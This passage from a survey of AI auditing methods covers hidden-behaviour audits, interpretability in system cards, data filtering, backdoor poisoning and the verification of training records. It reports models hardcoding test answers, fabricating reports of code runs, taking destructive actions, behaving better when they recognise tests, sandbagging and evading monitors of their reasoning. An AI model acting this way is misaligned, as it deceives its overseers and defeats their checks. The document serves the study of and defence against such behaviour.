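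The auditor also failed to use some of its evidence. One model cheated on programming tasks by hardcoding the expected answers. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

I would not read these results as a verdict on white-box access in general, which is a

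 broader matter than these five tools. The helper model gave the best black-box tools a large advantage, and a similar helper might also improve the white-box ones by choosing better prompts for them. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, neither kind of tool did much. The average success rate there was 22.2%, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

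### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

The newest of these studies, *How to train your model organism* (2026), examines how the way a flaw is planted in a model affects the audit. (A model organism is a model that researchers give a flaw in order to study it.) The study covers 163 models with planted biases in clinical reasoning. An auditing language model questioned each one and could give up two of its turns to see the output of a white-box tool.

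Black-box audits succeeded much more often on models whose outputs tended to state their bias (ρ = 0.79). A high success rate in an auditing experiment may therefore be due mainly to the models' outputs describing what researchers had planted. The study also scores a tool's raw output for relevant information, separately from the auditor's success with the tool. This separation is useful because the AuditBench auditor often had good evidence and missed its meaning.

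*Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that a tool that helps with planted behaviours may not help with natural ones. Planting may make white-box tools look better than they are. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues, who could infer the subject of a model's fine-tuning much more accurately by comparing its activations before and after than by prompting it. A tendency that develops gradually throughout training may leave a less obvious trace.

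But planting may also make the black-box tools look more effective than they are. Text completion worked best on models that had learned from documents, succeeding in more than 80% of runs, probably because it got them to reproduce something like those documents. User sampling exposed the favouritism towards Anthropic by producing users like those in the training conversations. A model that developed the same favouritism by accident might have no such material to reproduce.

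### Internal evidence in system cards

Developers now also use these tools on new models, where nobody knows the right answer. The most influential example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for test awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

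Nanda and colleagues conclude that the tests had been measuring evaluation awareness, not alignment. That is probably too strong, because steering can cause misbehaviour in ways other than by changing evaluation awareness. In AuditBench, it produced false confessions. *White-Box Interpretability* reports that steering Mythos Preview towards positive emotions made destructive actions more common, while steering it towards negative emotions made them less common. Still, the experiment gave Anthropic a good reason to distrust the 0%, which the test results alone had not done.

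Internal evidence can also help distinguish a mistake from a knowing violation. In its June 2026 report on Mythos 5, Anthropic says that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internals indicated it was aware these actions were transgressive.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes the current method. A Claude-based investigator reads a transcript together with explanations from a natural-language autoencoder, and looks for places where the explanations go beyond what the model wrote or did. Claude then groups the findings, and people review the groups.

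In one simulated conversation, the model spent many months supporting a user who had become dependent on it. It behaved well, and nobody mentioned grading, but the explanations of its activations repeatedly described the conversation as a graded exercise. In another case, the model rewrote the computer opponent for a browser game and reported that the second version won clearly in its runs, although it had no tools for running code. The explanations at that point included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session".

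Anyone who knew the model couldn't run code could have caught the false report without examining the model's internals. peralice caught something similar in Fable 5.2 from its output alone, by noticing that the numbers it claimed to have used differed from those in its code. The internal evidence adds a reason to think the model fabricated its claim rather than making a confused mistake. This matters to a developer deciding what to change in training.

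A more serious limitation is that Anthropic applied the method to transcripts that its behavioural monitoring had already flagged, mostly from an early version of the model. The method therefore mainly helped to explain known problems, and it can't show how often ordinary-looking transcripts contain hidden ones.

Anthropic concluded that the findings were consistent with earlier models and that none indicated significant misalignment. In the same document, it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The models' behaviour therefore influenced this rating more than their internals did.

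To check for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities, Anthropic relied on a brief black-box review of 800 transcripts and found no sign of it. This is fairly weak evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an auditing game by Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access was not enough to identify sandbagging models.

The November 2026 card for Mythos 5.2 reports a measure of internal test awareness. A judge model scored each audit transcript from 1 to 10 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). A score of 6 or more means that the internal readouts connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

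cheema objects that the card says almost nothing about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. This is a fair criticism. The 43% could consist mostly of cases where the model was more careful than usual, or of cases where it took risks because nothing seemed real. A judge's reading of the internals also can't establish that the awareness caused the choice. Steering experiments like the one on Sonnet 4.5 come closer to doing so.

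OpenAI's nearest counterpart to an interpretability audit examines written reasoning rather than activations. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A monitor that reads Astra's reasoning is therefore less likely to catch a problem.

### Access and reliability

Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous audits need more than black-box access, partly because queries give little insight into why a model behaves as it does. With the weights, an auditor can also use gradients to search for failures, or train the model further. AuditBench didn't test either method, so the success of its black-box tools is a weak argument against white-box access. Those tools also need more control over the model's text format than a normal chat interface provides, so an outside auditor with only a chat window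 would be limited to the 35.5% result.

Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that current tools are too imprecise to show that a model has no hidden aims, and that better versions are unlikely to become reliable enough. Black-box methods also have serious weaknesses, so Nanda favours interpretability as one of several layers of defence. Nanda's team has since moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it can measure practical progress. Nanda names the work on Sonnet 4.5 as an influence in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

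Jack Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic. Its interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, and now prioritises work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey worries that black-box monitoring will become less effective as models do more of their reasoning internally, and reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better at reasoning internally than earlier Claude models. If that continues, white-box tools could become necessary even though prompting beat them on a 70-billion-weight model.

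These positions are compatible, because an auditor can benefit from access to activations without being able to certify that a model is safe. How much an extra method adds depends on whether it misses the same problems as the others. Two methods that each miss half of all hidden problems will together miss a quarter if their misses are independent, but still half if they miss the same ones.

In AuditBench, an auditor given transcripts from Anthropic's Petri tool found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone. It found a concern with animal welfare in 37 runs with the transcripts and 60 with chat alone, so combining transcripts and chat could help. But the stronger training against confessing made nearly all the tools less effective on models that had learned from conversations, so a model that is good at hiding something may get past several kinds of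 check at once.

### When an audit finds nothing

The value of a clean result depends on the miss rate m, which is the share of hidden problems that an audit fails to find. Suppose a share π of models have a hidden aim, and the audit never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the probability that the model has a hidden aim is

πm / (πm + 1 − π).

If π is 10% and the audit misses 10% of hidden aims, a clean result reduces the probability that the model has a hidden aim to 1.1%. If the audit misses 78% of them, as the auditor did on AuditBench's hardest models, the probability falls only to 8%.

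Nobody knows m for a new frontier model. Even if planted behaviours were like natural ones, AuditBench couldn't supply it, because its auditor knew there was something to find and had ten guesses. The experiment also included no clean models, so it doesn't show how often the auditor would have raised a false alarm. Developers can't estimate m from past audits of real models either, because they know only about the problems that somebody eventually found.

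A miss rate measured on older models also may not hold for newer ones whose training data describes the audit tools. The research roundup *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of may and june* reports a finding that models learn to evade monitors of their written reasoning when their training data describes such monitors.

A positive finding is much easier to check than a negative one. When the autoencoder features pointed to AI regulation, the AuditBench auditor could ask the model about specific laws and see the bias in its answers. An auditor who finds nothing has no follow-up test like this and can only look again with other prompts or tools.

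## What can the training record establish?

The training record documents the computing power and data the developer used and how the model's error fell during training. This gives auditors another source of evidence when they inspect a finished model and can't be sure they looked in the right place. Most uses of the record require no new run, and some of it is available before the model exists.

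### From compute to loss

A language model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Like the formulas that predict accuracy from weight statistics, a scaling law comes from measurements of other networks, but its inputs are the size of the model and its training data. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) trained hundreds of language models and found that the final loss closely follows

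L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Their fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94. With ten times as many weights and tokens, the loss is 1.81. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so this improvement requires 100 times as much compute. It raises the typical probability of the correct token from about 14% to 16%, which is a poor guide to what the larger model can do.

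### From loss to abilities

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Performance improved predictably as the loss fell on only 18 (39%). On the others, it got worse with scale, improved and then declined, showed noise or no trend, or improved suddenly after a long flat stretch. Sudden improvement is the most troublesome pattern for safety because smaller models' scores don't predict it. The trend can also depend on the details of the study. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge, followed a clean trend in one study and rose and fell in another.

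The link between loss and ability is more reliable when the training data stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which models that had learned from the same data and reached the same loss had similar abilities, even if their size or architecture differed. This is much more useful to a developer scaling up one recipe than to a regulator comparing two companies, whose data will differ. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that researchers had not tried earlier methods of this kind on hard reasoning tasks such as olympiad programming.

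More flexible methods forecast accuracy better than standard formulas. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a network to forecast accuracy on 66 tasks, with an average error of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard formula. However, the network's inputs include the model's scores from earlier in training, so it still depends on test results.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated how high a score developers can reach with a given amount of compute. They collected the scores of thousands of open models and, for each benchmark, fitted a curve that 98% of the models should fall below. At 10²⁴ operations, the curve is at 83% for a test of following instructions and 54% for a set of hard maths problems. They then checked each curve against models from the following three months. On four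 of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within two percentage points of 98%, but in maths the score developers could reach with a given amount of compute kept rising.

Compute therefore gives a rough upper limit for some abilities, at least for a few months. But across all six benchmarks, accounting for compute reduced the average error in this share by only 1.4 percentage points, from 3.6 with a single ceiling to 2.2 with the curves.

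### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers use training compute as a stand-in for a model's ability before anyone has tested it. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which classifies it as a model with systemic risk. The European Commission's online copy of the provision, the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, still had this figure in July 2026. At 20 training tokens per weight, a common ratio, 10²⁵ operations would train a model with about 290 billion weights.

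California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), anyone who trains a model above that threshold, or starts to, counts as a frontier developer and must publish a report when releasing it. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

A threshold like this is simple, and developers can apply it in advance. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the EU Act expects developers to know before training ends that they will cross the threshold, since training takes considerable planning. SB 53 requires officials to review its definitions every year and to aim for ones that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify. A compute threshold also has an advantage over behavioral tests, though neither law mentions it. A model that behaves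 differently when it suspects it is being tested can change its test results, but not its training compute.

The main criticism is that compute is only loosely linked to risk, and the link keeps changing. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If training a model to a given level takes 10²⁶ operations today, it would take 10²⁵ in about two years at the lower rate, or about seven months at the higher rate. These averages may overstate the change for small developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the largest efficiency gains appear only at large scale, so developers with little compute have benefited much less.

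Developers can also make a model more capable without crossing a compute threshold. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises four ways that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute when the model runs. A model that tries a problem many times, or reasons at greater length, may match one trained with far more compute. California counts fine-tuning towards its total, and recital 111 of the EU Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, also counts generating synthetic data. Neither counts the compute used to run the finished model.

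Ansari concludes that thresholds are useful for initial screening but aren't sufficient regulation on their own. That seems right, and the EU Act partly reflects it. Recital 111 describes compute as only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", and the Commission can designate models below the threshold and must update the threshold when necessary. Regulators have good reason to examine a model that exceeds the threshold, but only weak evidence that a model is harmless if it doesn't.

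### Can missing data show a missing ability?

The training data offers more specific evidence than the total compute. If the data contains nothing about a subject, the model may be unable to help with it, whatever the prompt. Testing alone can't easily support that claim, because an untried prompt might work.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in the final phase. A less strict alternative for the final phase passed flagged documents to a small classifier, which kept those it judged harmless. All the filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

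O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with multiple-choice questions about biology that could be relevant to weapons. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the original questions right, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also used a version that scored each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, while their scores on general knowledge showed no clear decline.

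Trying to restore filtered-out knowledge through fine-tuning is a good way to distinguish a missing ability from a hidden one. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, but in tests the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant text.

This is strong evidence that the knowledge was absent, but its absence would not stop a determined attacker. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that undoing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing, given a suitable dataset. The dataset may be the main obstacle, because O'Brien and colleagues report that the text and questions for their own attacks had cost more than $200,000 to produce.

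A model can also use information in its prompt that it didn't learn in training. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. A record of the training data therefore can't establish what a model can do with a search engine. The record is also weaker evidence of a model's tendencies than of its knowledge. In other studies, removing toxic text from the training data sometimes made models easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for behaviour that requires no special knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise describes filtering as more effective for broad subjects than for narrow behaviours.

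A model can sometimes learn part of an ability from the data that remains after filtering. Maiwald and colleagues removed all viral proteins from the training data of protein sequence models with up to 3 billion weights. Larger filtered models were still better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, though the improvement with size was about 36% of that in unfiltered models. Filtering made the largest model only 2.8 percentage points worse at predicting which parts of a viral protein touch each other. The models apparently learned a lot about viral proteins from non-viral ones. Restoring the rest of the ability cost at most about $80 in computing.

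How training used the unwanted data can matter as well as whether the data was included. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with training steps designed to increase the model's loss on medical text. For a model with a billion weights, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text to match an unfiltered model's loss as after filtering alone. A list of training documents without the training procedure would not show this difference. It could even suggest that the suppressed model knew more about medicine, because that model was trained on medical text.

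### Data that looks harmless

Filtering also assumes that a person or classifier can recognise the relevant data. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found a case where this fails, which they called subliminal learning. In the procedure described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer containing anything but correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tune a "student" on the rest. The student becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal, although the fine-tuning data never mentioned animals.

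*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found the effect with code and written reasoning as well as numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the teacher paraphrased ordinary sentences. Training on its paraphrases made students 19.1 percentage points more likely to prefer dolphins when the sentences were unrelated to dolphins, and 18.1 points when they contradicted that preference. Inspecting the content of the paraphrases would not have revealed either effect.

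Nief and colleagues think the effect is too fragile to pass on traits reliably. In their experiments it appeared with LoRA adapters but not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but in only 13% with no system prompt, compared with 9% before training. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect in eight further tasks and presents a way to prevent it, but those experiments also used LoRA.

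Most of the evidence for subliminal learning also comes from teacher and student models that share a base model. It is therefore weak evidence about ordinary pretraining on text from many sources. Subliminal learning matters more when a developer trains a model on the output of a closely related one, which is common. A useful record would name the model that generated each synthetic dataset, so an evaluator could test that model for unwanted traits.

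Another option, training data attribution, uses gradients to estimate how much each example contributed to a behaviour, whatever the example seems to be about. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested three such methods. In one model, training on only the 10% of tokens that the best method ranked highest reproduced the full preference for dogs. The ranking was much less useful for a preference for elephants in the same model, and the team found no consistent explanation. Attribution also requires choosing a behaviour to trace, so it can't show that a dataset contains no hidden influences.

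Harmful data can also be recognisable but very rare. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used 250 documents to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). For the largest model, these documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

This makes spot checks of the data nearly useless against poisoning. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest dataset had about 155 million documents. By the rule of three, an inspector would have to read almost two million random documents for a 95% chance of seeing one of the 250 poisoned ones. Software can scan every document, but it has to be told what to look for. An attack could succeed even if 99.99% of a dataset were clean.

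### Proofs about error on new data

The record can also support a generalisation bound, a mathematically guaranteed limit on how much worse a network can do on new examples than on its training data. Calculating the bound doesn't require a separate test set.

If a network is chosen before anyone sees the data, its error rate on n independent examples falls more than t below its true error rate with probability at most exp(−2nt²), by Hoeffding's inequality. But training picks a network that does well on those particular examples, so the bound has to hold for every network that training might have picked.

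Compression makes this possible. There are at most 2ᴷ different files of K bits, so if a network can be compressed to K bits, it is one of at most 2ᴷ candidates. The chance that the training error is misleading by more than t for any of them is at most 2ᴷ exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

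With 100 million examples and δ = 0.05, a network that compresses to a million bits has a true error rate at most about 0.06 above its training error. For a billion bits, the added term is 1.86, and the bound is empty because no error rate exceeds 1. A network with 7 billion weights stored at 16 bits each takes up 112 billion bits, so a useful bound requires either extreme compression or far more examples. (The training error must be that of the compressed network, so somebody has to run it on the training data.)

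For years, such bounds were too loose to guarantee anything about language models. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, computed the first informative ones, for models with up to nearly a billion weights. They trained only a small set of adjustable numbers, which made the result easy to compress. A language model's loss has no upper limit, because the model can give the correct token a probability close to zero. To adapt the bound to this loss, they smoothed the predictions so that every probability stayed above a minimum.

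These bounds treated whole documents as the independent examples and applied to compressed models that wrote poor text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counted individual tokens instead, even though the tokens in a document depend on each other. A dataset has far more tokens than documents, so the models needed much less compression. The method gave meaningful bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion weights, including deployed models that write good text.

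This network is much larger than any formal verifier can handle, but the guarantee is also much weaker. It covers the average quality of next-token predictions on text like the training data. A chatbot's users write different text, and developers usually train the model further before release. The bound is also almost no help in assessing rare failures, because even if K were zero, the formula above would add 0.00012, or about one error in 8,000.

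A tighter version applies to networks that make no errors on their training examples, with an added term of (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n. For K = 0 and δ = 0.05 this is about 3/n, the rule of three again. But no language model predicts every token correctly, and applying this version to a rare harmful behaviour would require someone to label that behaviour throughout the data.

### Is the record genuine?

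All these conclusions depend on the record being true. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) observed that developers mostly made general, unverifiable claims about their data. A developer could leave a dataset off the list, understate the compute, or present a clean record from a different model.

A verifier can check the training record by repeating parts of the training. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes a method called proof-of-learning, from Jia and colleagues. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with a list of the data used in each interval and the settings needed to continue training. The verifier loads one set of saved weights, trains on the listed data, and compares the result with the next saved set. A large difference means the record is wrong. The comparison needs some tolerance because rounding can differ between machines.

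*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) extends this idea to a "proof of training data", a procedure for convincing a verifier that particular data produced a given set of weights. The developer commits to the training's random seed in advance, and so can't choose convenient random numbers afterwards. The procedure also checks the saved weights against the data listed for the training interval just before they were saved. A model temporarily does better on examples it has just seen, so if the weights show no such improvement on that data, the developer probably didn't train on it. This check needs only forward passes, so it takes less computation than repeating the training. In the paper's experiments, the procedures caught a wide variety of attacks, including all the known attacks on proof-of-learning.

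Large deceptions are easier to catch than small ones. Suppose a record has 1,000 intervals and a verifier repeats 30 at random. The verifier has a 96% chance of checking at least one falsified interval if the developer falsified 100, but only a 3% chance if the developer falsified one. The 250 poisoned documents in the experiment above came to about 420,000 tokens, which could easily fit into one interval. Repeating every interval would leave none unchecked, but it would take as much compute as the original training, and a very small change to the data might still be hard to distinguish from rounding.

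The verifier also needs access to the saved weights and the data, which companies consider valuable secrets. Total compute may be easier to confirm from outside. Ansari describes a proposal by Heim and colleagues for cloud companies to keep records of their customers' computing and help verify it. Those records could expose a developer who reported 10²⁴ operations after renting enough chips for 10²⁶, but they wouldn't show which data the model was trained on.
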